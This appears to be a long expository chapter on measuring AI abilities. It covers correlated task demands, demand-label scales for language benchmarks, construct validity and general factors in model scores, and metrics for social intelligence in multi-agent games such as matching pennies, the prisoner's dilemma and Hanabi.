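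Task demands are seldom perfectly correlated, but even a partial correlation makes the estimates less precise. In linear regression with two causes, a correlation of r between them multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by 1 / (1 − r²). In the Animal-AI tasks that Burnell and colleagues examined, rewards that were further away also tended to be behind the agent, with a correlation of 0.66. By this rule, an evaluation would need about 1.8 times as many tasks to estimate both effects as precisely as it could if distance and position were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.95, it would need about ten times as many.

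Mixing turning round with covering long distances is tolerable in the competition's layout because both count as demands on navigation. Measuring them as two separate abilities would have been much harder.

### Labelling the demands of language tasks

Unlike the distance to a reward, the amount of reasoning in an examination question can't be measured directly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides scoring guides for 18 demands that a question can make. Eleven concern thinking skills, such as logical reasoning or understanding other minds, and five concern areas of knowledge. The last two are how unusual the question is and how long it takes to complete. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above", with examples for every level. A false-belief story, for example, might be at level 4 for understanding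 other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The length label accounts for tasks that contain many small demands, such as ten simple additions graded as one question. A separate label records how hard the answer is to guess.

The language model GPT-4o then labelled 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also labelled a sample and discussed their differences until they reached a consensus. The average rank correlation between GPT-4o's labels and theirs was 0.86.

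The labels can show that a benchmark lacks specificity before anyone runs a model on it. One benchmark of civil service exam questions is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but its questions also show considerable demands on most of the other scales. Several tests of reasoning about time have the opposite fault. Their demands fall in such a narrow range that the tests can hardly distinguish a good system from an excellent one.

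To estimate an ability, Zhou and colleagues take the questions at each level of one demand and discard those where any other demand is higher. They plot the success rate at each level, fit a logistic curve, and define the ability as the level at which the system would succeed half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and correctly answered 62% of the questions used for this estimate. Repeating the hardest questions many times would push that percentage below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3.

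Discarding questions that demand more of another ability doesn't fully isolate the one being measured, because the remaining questions can demand just as much of another. Suppose a model has enough scientific knowledge for level 5 but can only reason at level 3. It will fail many level 4 science questions that also require level 4 reasoning, so its knowledge will be underestimated. A layout would estimate both abilities together, which could avoid this problem if the questions varied enough. Questions that make only one demand would help either method, but Zhou and colleagues found very few of them. Some of the demands they measured also tend to rise together. For example, the scale for forming new concepts correlates above 0.8 with two others.

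They tested the labels by using them to predict whether each of 15 language models would answer a given question correctly. For each model, they trained an assessor on the labels and compared it with two that used the question's text. One was a fine-tuned language model, and the other used *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The table below gives the chance that an assessor rates a random question the model answered correctly as more likely to be answered correctly than a random question it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

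| Questions to predict | Demand labels | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as in training | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the labels did no better than the fine-tuned model, although the assessor that used them took four seconds to train instead of 300 hours on a graphics processor. The labels' advantage grew as the questions became less familiar, as a tester would expect if the labels describe something general about the questions.

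But the advantage nearly disappeared for some reasoning models. On new benchmarks, the labels scored 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, and the fine-tuned model scored 0.70. Zhou and colleagues think the labels predicted less well on new benchmarks mainly because the training questions covered too few of the possible combinations of demands. They add that the set had too few extremely difficult questions to challenge the strongest models; o1 answered 84% of the whole set correctly.

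These results support the labels more than they support the ability profiles. The assessors learned from the labels and each model's past results, and could combine the demands in whatever way predicted best. They never used the estimated abilities. The labels can therefore predict well even if the profile attributes a weakness to the wrong ability. Researchers have since reused the labels for prediction. For example, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses them to estimate the risk of a wrong answer before the model responds.

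### Agreement with other tests

An estimate of reading ability should correlate strongly with scores on other reading tests (convergent validity) and less strongly with scores on arithmetic tests (discriminant validity). This comparison is informative only if the tests differ in format, since two multiple-choice tests may correlate simply because both reward skill at multiple-choice questions.

Psychologists deal with this by measuring several abilities (*traits*) with several kinds of test (*methods*) and comparing all the correlations. This is called *multi-trait multi-method* analysis. Suppose 50% of the variance in each score comes from the ability, 30% from the format and 20% from random error. Suppose also that reading and arithmetic ability correlate at 0.4, and that the effects of the two formats are independent of each other and of the abilities.

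| Two tests of | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same ability in the same format | 0.80 |
| The same ability in different formats | 0.50 |
| Different abilities in the same format | 0.50 |
| Different abilities in different formats | 0.20 |

The third figure is the sum of 0.30 from the shared format and 0.50 × 0.4 from the related abilities. A tester who used only multiple-choice questions would see correlations of 0.80 within an ability and 0.50 between abilities, and might conclude that the tests work well and the two abilities are closely related. Adding a second format reveals that sharing a format raises a correlation by as much as 0.30.

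*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to language models. It treats an observed difference in a model's answers as the sum of a trait effect, a method effect and random error. For example, if translating a question changes a model's answers but rewording it doesn't, the cause is probably the change of language rather than a general instability.

The framework sorts nine existing measures into three traits: how unstable a model's answers are, what position it takes, and how many viewpoints it covers. This fits oddly with the original method, because instability measures how much the wording or language affects the answers, so one of the traits is partly an effect of the method. The framework also excludes logic, arithmetic and computer code, where changing one character can reverse the meaning of an answer. It is therefore more useful for studying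 models' opinions than for isolating most of the abilities that benchmarks measure.

To interpret a correlation between two tests, researchers also need to know how strongly the abilities should be related. A correlation of 0.5 between tests of reasoning and memory is reassuring if the two abilities should be moderately related, but worrying if they should be independent. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should work out these expectations before they build a benchmark. A *nomological network*, an idea from Cronbach and Meehl, is a theory of how a construct relates to other constructs and to observable results.

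For reasoning, Freiesleben would start with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. It has narrow tasks at the bottom, such as continuing a number sequence, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor at the top that explains why the broad abilities correlate. A good reasoning benchmark would cover several of the narrow tasks, and its scores would relate to those for memory and other abilities roughly as the theory predicts.

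Freiesleben considers two alternatives. The philosopher and psychologist Denny Borsboom requires that an ability exist and cause the test scores. Freiesleben thinks this requirement is too strict for language models, because researchers have found internal mechanisms for narrow skills such as addition but not for anything as broad as reasoning. Messick asks whether the evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from a score, but Freiesleben thinks this helps little in deciding what reasoning is.

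Borsboom objects that few psychological terms have a unique place in such a network. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks are thin because it is hard to give the same people dozens of different tests, whereas this is easy with a language model. That answers the practical part of the objection, but more correlations would not settle what the word "reasoning" should mean, and a network borrowed from human psychology may be wrong for machines. Freiesleben accepts that the network for language models may differ from the human one.

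According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) tried to sort the results of 591 language models into abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory but could not find an acceptable fit. They got an acceptable fit only with a simpler statistical model in which a single general factor influenced every test.

### One general factor

*Factor analysis* explains the correlations among many scores with a small number of hidden quantities, or factors. Studies of language models often find one very large factor. In Ilić and Gignac's study, it accounted for about 66% of the variance in the scores. Ruan and colleagues (2024) used a related method on 77 models and found that a single component accounted for about 80%.

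If nearly all tests measure the same thing, an ability profile contains little more than a single score. A mathematics test would correlate with a history test because both reflect how good the model is overall, so the discriminant check would fail. It is hard to tell whether this general factor is a real general ability or an effect of model size, since larger models tend to do better at almost everything.

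*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* compares the results of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks, including counting objects, detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as they change places. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64. It was still 0.48 after controlling for the number of parameters in each model, so model size explains only part of the correlation.

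The thesis then compares several factor models. Some assume that scores rise linearly with ability, while others use a logistic curve. Some also include the size of each evaluated model as a cause of its abilities. The table gives the share of the common variance that the largest factors explain.

| Factor model | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, without size | 72% | 16% | not given |
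| Logistic curve, without size | 41% | 37% | 14% |
| Logistic curve, with size | 41% | 36% | 14% |

Much of the dominant factor's dominance may have come from fitting straight lines to curved relationships. In the second row, using a logistic curve is enough to break up the factor, and adding model size then changes almost nothing. The thesis instead concludes that the factor is an illusion that stands in for model size and disappears once size is included. The three remaining factors also rise with size, so they probably correlate with each other, and a general factor could still account for those correlations, as it does in the human theory.

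The new model also predicted results on held-out tasks, with an average error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the method that Ruan and colleagues used. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the average improvement came from a single task, which required working out when someone could have done something.

Two further problems call for caution about a general factor in such data. All 19 tasks were multiple-choice, so the correlations include any effect of the shared format, and we cannot estimate its size from these data. The 4,395 models also have only 64 different architectures, so they are not independent cases. Ilić and Gignac had cut a similar collection from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates.

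Two abilities can also correlate strongly across models and still be separate. If every large model reads and reasons well and every small one does both badly, the scores can't distinguish reading from reasoning. This resembles the problem of two demands that rise together, but the tester needs different systems instead of different tasks. A small model that reasons well would help. Zhou and colleagues, whose study included some models of this kind, found that knowledge depended mainly on size, whereas training models to write out their reasoning improved logical and quantitative reasoning even in fairly small ones. A single general score would hide this difference.

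This is why the number of factors can change with the choice of models. A 2023 study of 29 early models found three factors, while Ilić and Gignac found one dominant factor a year later. Zhou and colleagues take such changes as a reason to estimate each model's abilities from its own results. The estimates then don't depend on which other models the tester includes, but they don't show that the abilities are distinct. To show that, a tester still has to compare models, or change one ability in a single model and see whether the others stay the same.

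In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues reported that many safety benchmarks correlate with general capability, so a developer could appear to make a model safer merely by making it more capable. If a safety benchmark correlates 0.8 with the general factor, it shares 64% of its variance with that factor. If another 10% is random error, at most 26% can be specific to safety.

The MASK benchmark addresses this problem by scoring honesty and accuracy separately. Only accuracy rose with training computation, so the two scores pass a discriminant check that a combined score would have failed. However, a safety test can correlate strongly with general capability and still be valid. A model may need to understand a dangerous request to refuse it, and more capable models may really be better at that. To check the test's validity, a tester could compare models of similar general capability whose safety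 training differs. If their scores are similar, either the training had no effect or the test doesn't measure what the training changed.

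## When an environment with several agents requires social ability

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo use an example to show that a test can contain several agents without testing anything social. Two agents each have to find the way out of a maze. The mazes are identical but separate, and neither agent can see or affect the other. Both receive the average of their two results as a reward. Each agent's reward depends on its partner, but the agent can only solve its own maze, as it would alone.

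Changing the rewards doesn't make the environment require social ability. The tester could reward each agent only for its own maze, or for its own result minus the other's, which would look like a contest. In either case, an agent still couldn't do better by paying attention to the other. When the agents share the average, their rewards correlate perfectly even though they don't interact, so a correlation between rewards doesn't show interaction.

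This is a problem for the two researchers' definition of social intelligence as performance among other agents, which they write as a weighted sum:

social intelligence = Σ w(environment) × w(position) × w(line-up) × R

R is the agent's average reward, a *line-up* is a list of background agents, and the weights w reflect how much each case matters. The definition counts only performance, so a generous and outgoing agent that gets poor results does not count as socially intelligent. But the formula does not exclude the two mazes.

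The researchers therefore want to remove from the sum the problems that general intelligence alone can solve, such as the mazes, and those in which no intelligence helps. In the remaining problems, an agent should have to understand or influence the other agents to reach its own goals. To find such problems, the researchers propose several measures of how much the agents in an environment affect each other.

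### Dependence on the other agents

The basic idea is to replace the background agents and see what changes. *Action dependency* (AD) is the degree to which the evaluated agent then behaves differently. The tester puts it in the same environment with one line-up, u, and then with another, v, and compares its actions. The measure is the weighted average over all pairs of different line-ups:

AD = Σ w(u) w(v) D(A_u, A_v) / Σ w(u) w(v)

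A_u is the agent's sequence of actions with line-up u, and D is the difference between two results. If chance plays a part, two runs can differ by luck alone, so A_u is instead the probability of each possible sequence. In the simplest version, D is 1 if the results differ and 0 if they don't. With equal weights, AD is then the share of pairs in which the agent's behaviour changes.

*Reward dependency* (RD) makes the same comparison for the agent's expected average reward, R_u:

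RD = Σ w(u) w(v) D(R_u, R_v) / Σ w(u) w(v)

A test needs this measure as well, because agents can react to each other without affecting each other's rewards.

*Slot reward dependency* (SRD) shows whether agents have shared or opposed interests. A *slot* is a position in the environment, such as goalkeeper. For slots i and j, the measure is the correlation between their rewards across the line-ups:

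SRD = corr(R_i, R_j)

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo define a team as a set of slots that always receive the same reward, so the correlation between two teammates' rewards is 1. For two opponents in a game where one side gains exactly what the other loses, it is −1. A correlation of 0 does not prove that the rewards are independent, because correlation can miss some relationships, so the tester should look at RD first.

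The researchers describe a whole test by averaging each measure over the evaluated agents and the positions they can play. These averages describe the test for those agents and are not scores for social ability.

Suppose an agent in the maze example always gets out, and that getting out is worth 1 and failing is worth −1. The agent receives 1 if its partner also gets out and 0 if its partner fails. For these two partners, RD is 1, and SRD is also 1 because the agents share their reward. Only AD shows that nothing social is happening. It is 0 because the agent takes the same route whichever partner it has.

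Even AD can be misleading if the agents repeat the mazes and see their reward each time. An agent that tries a new route after a low reward will behave differently with a weak partner, so its AD will be above 0 even though it is only treating its partner's failure as its own.

### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is simple enough that these measures can be calculated by hand. Two players each show heads or tails at the same time. If the coins match, the first player gets 1 and the second gets −1. If they differ, the rewards are reversed. The players repeat this for many rounds and can see each other's earlier choices.

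Suppose the evaluated agent is the first player, who wins on a match, and that there are two background agents. One always shows heads and the other always shows tails. The table gives the long-run results for four possible players.

| Evaluated agent | Reward against "always heads" | Reward against "always tails" | AD | RD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows tails | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies the opponent's last move | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
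| Plays at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows heads until it loses, then plays at random | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the player that always shows tails, the formula compares heads with tails and tails with heads. Each comparison has a weight of ½ × ½, or ¼. The player's actions are the same against both opponents, so D is 0 both times and AD is 0. Its rewards are −1 and 1, so D is 1 both times and RD is (¼ + ¼) / (¼ + ¼), or 1. (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo state that D is 1 when two results are equal, but their own calculations count 1 when they differ.)

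The copier begins with a random move. From the second round on, it shows heads to one opponent and tails to the other, so its AD is 1. It also wins all of those rounds, so its average reward approaches 1 against both opponents and its RD is 0.

In a short game, RD can depend on the copier's first move. If the copier always opens with heads, then over ten rounds it averages 1 against "always heads" and 0.8 against "always tails", because it loses the first round against the latter. Under the simple version of D, this counts as a complete difference, so RD is 1. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo also suggest dividing the difference by the sum of the two absolute values, which gives 0.2 / 1.8, or about 0.11. This version is more sensible for short games because the resulting RD falls gradually towards 0 as the game gets longer.

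Neither measure is sufficient alone. A high RD can come from a player that ignores its opponent. The player that always shows tails, for example, wins or loses depending only on whom it meets. A high AD shows that a player reacts to its opponent, but not that reacting improves its results.

A low RD is also ambiguous. The copier and the random player both have an RD of 0, the copier because it adapts successfully to both opponents and the random player because its opponents can't change its average. If the copier were the second player, who wins when the coins differ, it would lose every round after the first but still have an AD of 1 and an RD of 0. So even the two measures together can't distinguish the best result from the worst.

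The last player in the table has the maximum on both measures, although it gives up after one loss and does worse than the copier. High values show that the other agents affect what a player does and what it receives, but not that the player needs any social skill to do well.

### Anticipation

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore add a measure of whether agents benefit from anticipating each other. They admit that the idea is hard to formalise and offer only an approximation, which compares results with a particular agent to results with a random one that no agent can anticipate.

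For two opponents, *competitive anticipation* is

½ × [R(agent against opponent) − R(agent against random player)]

For two teammates, *cooperative anticipation* is

¼ × [R_i(both together) + R_j(both together) − R_i(first with random partner) − R_j(second with random partner)]

The fractions keep the results between −1 and 1. A negative value means the agents do worse than they would with a random player.

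In matching pennies, every agent averages 0 against a random player, because a random coin matches any choice half the time. The competitive formula therefore reduces to half the agent's ordinary reward. The copier gets ½ against either opponent, the highest possible value in this game. But the player that always shows tails also gets ½ against "always tails", without anticipating its opponent's choice.

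The researchers make this worse when they combine these values, because they count only each evaluated agent's best result against any background agent. With "always heads" and "always tails" as opponents, the copier and the player that always shows tails both get ½. Averaging over the two opponents would give the copier ½ and the other player 0. Those values describe the players better, although they are still only half of each player's average reward.

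The formula for cooperative anticipation fails in a similar way in the two mazes. Two agents that both find their way out receive 1 each. If a random agent never gets out in the time allowed, either of them would receive 0 with a random partner. The formula gives ¼ × (1 + 1 − 0 − 0), or ½, although neither agent anticipated anything. Two friends who have to pick the same one of two doors would get the same value if they had learned each other's habits, since they would receive 1 together and average 0 with a random partner. The value therefore can't be used to distinguish a partner who coordinates well from one who is simply competent.

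Even a player that predicts its opponent may only be predicting a sequence. Suppose the opponent repeats heads, heads, tails. The copier matches only one round in three and averages −⅓, worse than a random player. A program that learns the pattern can win every round, but it would do equally well against a recording, so it doesn't need any idea of what another player wants or believes. Other researchers have proposed matching pennies as an intelligence test under the name "adversarial sequence prediction". In a 2011 tournament between computer programs, only those that could find patterns in their opponents' play did better than random.

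A tester could make the game more demanding by using an opponent that reacts to the evaluated agent. For example, the opponent could always show the opposite of the agent's last move. The agent can then win every round after the first by alternating between heads and tails, because it knows how its own move will affect the opponent's next one. The tester could play the agent against live opponents and against recordings of their earlier games. If the agent did no better against the live ones, the test would provide no evidence that it was using its influence over them.

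A better result against live opponents would still not prove that the agent thinks about other minds. If an opponent follows a fixed rule, the agent can learn how it responds to each action without treating it as another player.

### Verdicts on five games

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo examined five well-known games and concluded that none of them is a valid test of social intelligence. For each game, they give the range of values that each measure could take with different evaluated and background agents. They proved some of these ranges and estimated others.

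| Game | Main reason for rejecting it | Basis for the ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | Tests only competition | Proofs |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Has no cooperation within a team | Proofs, apart from one conjecture |
| Predator-prey | Can't measure higher levels of ability | Proofs, one conjecture and five approximations |
| Pac-Man | Can't measure higher levels of ability | Informal estimates |
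| RoboCup soccer | Requires other abilities, such as understanding motion | Informal estimates |

The researchers prove that SRD is always −1 in matching pennies, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. They object that a random player can draw on average against even a very intelligent opponent, and that some programs may beat people at this game even though they can do nothing else.

In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners each decide whether to blame the other for a crime. Payoffs range from −1 to 1. Both prisoners get ⅓ if neither blames the other and −⅓ if both do. If only one blames the other, that prisoner gets 1 and the other gets −1. The prisoners' interests are not fixed in advance, so SRD can be anywhere from −1 to 1, depending on how they play.

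With the right background agents, the prisoner's dilemma also guarantees an RD of 1. For example, one background agent could always cooperate and another could always blame. Any evaluated agent will average at least ⅓ with the first and at most −⅓ with the second, so its two results must differ even if it ignores them both.

The game shows another weakness of the anticipation measure, which is that an agent can get a higher value by playing worse against a random opponent. An agent could blame its opponent until the opponent blames it once, and then always cooperate. Against an opponent that always cooperates, this agent gets 1 every round. A random opponent will soon blame it, and from then on it averages −⅓. Its competitive anticipation is therefore ½ × (1 + ⅓), or ⅔, the maximum for this game. An agent that always blames would do just as well against the cooperator but would average ⅓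 against the random opponent, so its value would be ⅓.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo reject the prisoner's dilemma mainly because each player is its own team, so the game can't test cooperation between teammates. They also object that even an intelligent agent scores poorly against an opponent who always blames. That makes the raw score hard to interpret, but it still distinguishes agents that learn to protect themselves, which get about −⅓, from those that keep cooperating, which get −1.

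In the predator-prey game, three predators have six moves to catch one prey on a 4-by-4 grid with some squares blocked. The game involves both competition and cooperation, and cooperative anticipation can range from −1 to 1. The researchers estimate that, with well-chosen background agents, RD would be at least 13/28 (about 0.46) whichever agents they evaluated.

Predators who coordinate well always catch the prey. Once they reach that level, a better predator can't get a higher score and a better prey can't escape. Predators on the same team also receive the same reward, so a single game can't show which of them is better.

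SRD is exactly 0 in this game, even though the agents' interests are related. The three pairs of predators each have a value of 1, and the three pairs of a predator and the prey each have a value of −1, so the six values average to 0. The average therefore depends on how many players each team has, as well as on how far their interests conflict.

**Pac-Man.** A player collects pills in a maze while four ghosts chase it. The researchers didn't calculate the ranges for this game, and for some they assumed the game resembles predator-prey. They consider it a somewhat valid test at low levels of ability. At high levels, ghosts that work together can catch Pac-Man whatever it does.

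**RoboCup soccer.** Two teams of five robots play each other. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo like that the game requires both teamwork and competition, and that it gets harder as the opponents improve, so it can test agents at many levels. It is also the only one of the five games where one agent can directly restrict another's choices, which a robot does by knocking another over.

They reject soccer because a robot also has to predict where the ball will go. A robot that understands its teammates perfectly but misjudges the ball will play badly, and its low score will look like poor teamwork. Soccer is the only one of the five games that they reject because it also tests other abilities. They reject the others because each leaves out part of social intelligence or stops measuring it above some level.

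The estimates for soccer are rough. The researchers argue that the game may not put players in a strict order because, in human leagues, two teams may repeatedly draw with each other while a third beats one and loses to the other. They also report an SRD of 0, but their formula gives an average of (4 − 5) / 9, or about −0.11, because each player has four teammates, with a value of 1, and five opponents, with a value of −1. The error is small and doesn't affect their verdict, which depends on the ball.

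The proofs don't settle the verdicts on the other games' validity either, so all five verdicts rest on argument. The proofs establish the highest and lowest values that a measure could take with any agents, and for AD and RD that range is 0 to 1 in all five games. A poor choice of background agents can reduce both measures to 0 in every game. For example, if they all behave identically, replacing one with another changes nothing. The researchers say the measures would be more informative with a fixed set of background agents, because a tester could then compare the games as they would actually be used.

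The researchers also judged how practical each game would be as a test. The prisoner's dilemma was the only one they considered reliable and the only one where an agent's result doesn't depend on which position it plays. Matching pennies, the prisoner's dilemma and predator-prey produce results quickly, while the other two must be played for a long time or repeatedly. The researchers call these practical features instrumental and covered them in a separate conference paper, *Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds* (2015).

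From these comparisons, they describe the environment they want. It would have at least two teams of at least two agents each, so that agents have to both compete and cooperate. Agents would affect each other's rewards and limit each other's choices. There would be no easy strategy that every intelligent agent settles on, since such a strategy would give them all the same score. The agents would also move through many different spaces, so that they couldn't specialise in one.

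They recognise that this last feature also tests spatial ability, since an agent has to find its way around any space. A tester could in theory work out how much of the score comes from spatial ability and subtract it, but they think this would be very difficult. They suggest instead using spaces where other abilities give no real advantage, or using enough different spaces that the advantages average out. Variety would help if some agents were good in mazes and others in open fields, but an agent that finds its way well everywhere would keep its advantage however many spaces the tester added.

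## How the other agents affect the score

In a game with several agents, changing the other agents can change which of two systems scores higher. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore call social intelligence a relative property. A claim about it is incomplete until the tester says which other agents took part and how much weight each had.

Take two new systems, again called A and B, that play a cooperative game with skilled partners and with weak ones:

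| Partners | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| All skilled | 90% | 70% |
| All weak | 20% | 50% |
| Half of each | 55% | 60% |

A tester who uses only skilled partners will rank A first, and one who uses an even mix will rank B first. If p is the share of skilled partners, A succeeds in 20 + 70p percent of games and B in 50 + 20p percent, so A leads only when p is above 0.6.

If the tester knows which partners the system will eventually work with, the mix can match them. Otherwise, reporting the first two rows is better than reporting the average, because the rows show that A depends much more on its partner.

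More skilled background agents make a game easier when they are teammates and harder when they are opponents, so a tester should report the two cases separately. The evaluated agent's own role also affects its score. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) describes a bargaining study in which playing the buyer was harder for language models than playing the seller. Larger models did better as sellers but not as buyers, so testing only one role would give a misleading picture of progress.

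### The circularity problem

A test of social ability needs background agents that have some social ability themselves, since there is little to understand about an agent that moves at random. But the tester needs such a test to find out which agents have that ability.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo describe an earlier proposal to turn this circle into a recursion. The tester measures how well each agent in a starting population does among the others, then gives more weight to the successful ones. The reweighted population becomes the background for the next round. The two researchers note that it isn't easy to derive a definition of social intelligence or a method for building tests from this procedure.

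The outcome can depend on the starting population. Suppose agents succeed only with partners that use the same signal, and 60% of agents use a red flag while 40% use a blue one. Red-flag agents succeed 60% of the time and blue-flag agents 40%. If each group's new weight is its old weight times its success rate, the red share rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. If the blue group had started with 60%, it would have taken over instead. The procedure has selected the more common convention, although neither group is more socially able.

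Melting Pot is Google DeepMind's collection of games for testing groups of agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) predicts that the tests will improve as researchers add newer agents to the background populations that later agents are tested with. But scores against a new population aren't comparable with scores against the old one, so testers have to rerun the older systems.

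A tester can partly avoid this circularity by choosing background agents for their behavior rather than their ability. For example, a tester can specify a partner that cooperates until someone betrays it without having to measure social ability.

### Cyclic results

Sometimes no ranking exists, even when every result is known exactly. Suppose system X beats Y in 70% of games, Y beats Z in 70%, and Z beats X in 70%. Each system averages 50% against the other two, so a league table would show a three-way tie even though every match has a clear favourite.

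Entering a second copy of one system also breaks the tie. With two copies of Z, the averages become 43% for X, 57% for Y and 50% for each Z. Y comes first only because it beats Z, which now appears twice. A second copy of X instead would have put Z first.

Elo ratings give each player one number and predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. No set of numbers can describe this cycle, because X would have to be rated above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X. Tešić and colleagues warn that many rating methods rely on averaging and are therefore very sensitive to such cycles.

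"Re-evaluating Evaluation" also describes *Nash averaging*, which chooses the opponents' weights by treating the choice of system as a game. The weights form an equilibrium, a mix of systems that no single system can beat on average. In the example, X, Y and Z each get a third of the weight. If a second copy of Z is added, the two copies share Z's third, so all the systems still score 50%.

This solves the problem of duplicates, but scores still depend on which systems enter. If a new system beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and the others' scores then depend only on their results against it. Tešić and colleagues add that equilibria can take a lot of computation to find and that each describes only one combination of strategies.

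Before interpreting a cycle, a tester should check that it is real. If three systems are equally good and no match ends in a draw, chance alone will produce an apparent cycle in a quarter of three-way contests.

### Credit within a team

When teammates share a reward, the score doesn't show how much each one contributed. The standard way to divide the credit is the *Shapley value*, which averages how much a member adds to the team's score over every order in which the members could have joined.

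Suppose a reader and a negotiator work as a team. The negotiator alone would score 40, the reader alone would score 10, and together they score 90. If the negotiator joins first, it adds 40 and the reader adds 50. If the reader joins first, it adds 10 and the negotiator adds 80. The negotiator's Shapley value is therefore (40 + 80) / 2, or 60, and the reader's is (50 + 10) / 2, or 30.

If a weaker negotiator takes over, scoring 20 alone and 40 with the reader, the reader adds 20 when it joins second and 10 when it joins first. Its Shapley value falls to 15, so it gets half the credit even though it reads as well as before. The Shapley value divides a particular team's result fairly, but it doesn't measure a member's ability independently of the team.

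It also requires a result for every possible group of members. A team of five has 31 such groups and a team of 20 has more than a million, so researchers use approximations that need fewer games. In many games a smaller group can't play, so the tester has to fill the empty places with substitutes. The credit then depends on how good the substitutes are.

A tester who only wants to compare two systems can take a simpler approach, keeping the rest of the team fixed and giving each system the same place in turn. Any difference in team score is then due to the swap, although it may not hold with other teammates. The tester can also measure something about the members besides the shared result. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) reports both the score in a cooperative card game and a theory-of-mind score, which reflects how well the agents infer each other's reasons.

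### Choosing the partners

Testers have five main options, and each adds something of its own to the score.

| Background agents | What they help to isolate | What else affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the evaluated system | Coordination between identical agents | Habits that only the copies share |
| Scripted partners | The response to one known behaviour | Skill at exploiting the script |
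| A fixed population | Differences between systems that face the same partners | The choice of population, and any training against it |
| Unfamiliar partners | Adaptation to strangers | Which strangers the system happens to meet |
| People | Performance with human partners or opponents | Language, speed, and the people's own skill and expectations |

Self-play, in which a system plays with copies of itself, is easy to run and requires no other agents. But two systems tested this way have different partners as well as different abilities. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) warns that agents can appear to make progress when they have only adapted more closely to each other's behaviour.

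The card game Hanabi shows how large this effect can be. Players work together to lay out cards in order, for a maximum score of 25. They can see everyone's cards except their own, so they rely on a limited number of clues from their teammates. Agents that train together can develop private conventions. For example, a clue about red cards might mean "discard your oldest card", which would confuse a partner who trained separately. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialised agents scored about 24 in two-player games with copies of themselves but did substantially worse with unfamiliar partners.

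Ramesh and colleagues also tested 17 language models at Hanabi. Most of their games used self-play, but some used *cross-play*, in which different systems share a team. They put one Grok 3 Mini on a team with one to four copies of o4-mini. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9, teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. Even in five-player teams, where the stronger model took only a fifth of the turns, replacing one weaker player raised the score by about 1.7 points.

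A language model that hasn't trained at Hanabi with copies of itself has no private conventions that a different partner wouldn't know, which may explain why the mixed teams' scores did not collapse. But the experiment tested only one pair of models, and every mixed team had exactly one strong player, so the evidence doesn't support the paper's broader statement that cross-play performance "scales smoothly with model capability". Ramesh and colleagues call the result preliminary and ask for tests of more combinations.

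The stronger player's advantage may not be entirely social either. In these games, each model had to keep its own record of what everyone knew about their cards. When software supplied the deductions, Grok 3 Mini scored about 2.1 points more and o4-mini about 3.7 more, narrowing the gap between them from 3.6 points to about 2. More than 40% of Grok 3 Mini's lead may have come from better record-keeping. The version with supplied deductions also included strategy advice, so the comparison doesn't exactly isolate the effect of record-keeping.

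**Scripted partners.** With a scripted partner, the tester can ask a precise question, such as whether a system stops cooperating with a partner that always betrays it. The partner behaves the same way for every system and every repetition. But a system can do well by learning the script, as the copier did in matching pennies, and a good result may not carry over to a partner that adapts.

If every system is tested with the same varied population of agents, differences between their scores can't come from differences in the agents they met. But developers with access to the population can train their systems against it. A population of language models is also hard to keep fixed, because a model's play depends on its instructions. DeepSeek R1 scored 6 out of 25 in an earlier benchmark's two-player Hanabi games, but it scored 14.2 when Ramesh and colleagues used a simple prompt. The tester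 therefore has to fix the prompt and the surrounding software as well as the model.

**Unfamiliar partners.** Keeping the background agents secret until the test prevents developers from preparing for them individually. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) points out that a tester can create a new challenge this way without changing the game. Any auxiliary demands of the game then stay the same. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) applies the approach to language-model agents whose interests partly conflict with their partners'. The difficulty of such a test depends on how much the new partners resemble those a system already knows.

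Human partners are the most relevant choice for a system that will work with people, but they are expensive, differ from one another and learn during the test. The survey by Feng and colleagues includes Cicero, an AI agent that ranked in the top 10% of participants in online games of Diplomacy, where players negotiate alliances in ordinary language. That rank depends on who else took part, and it reflects Cicero's language and planning abilities as well as its negotiation.

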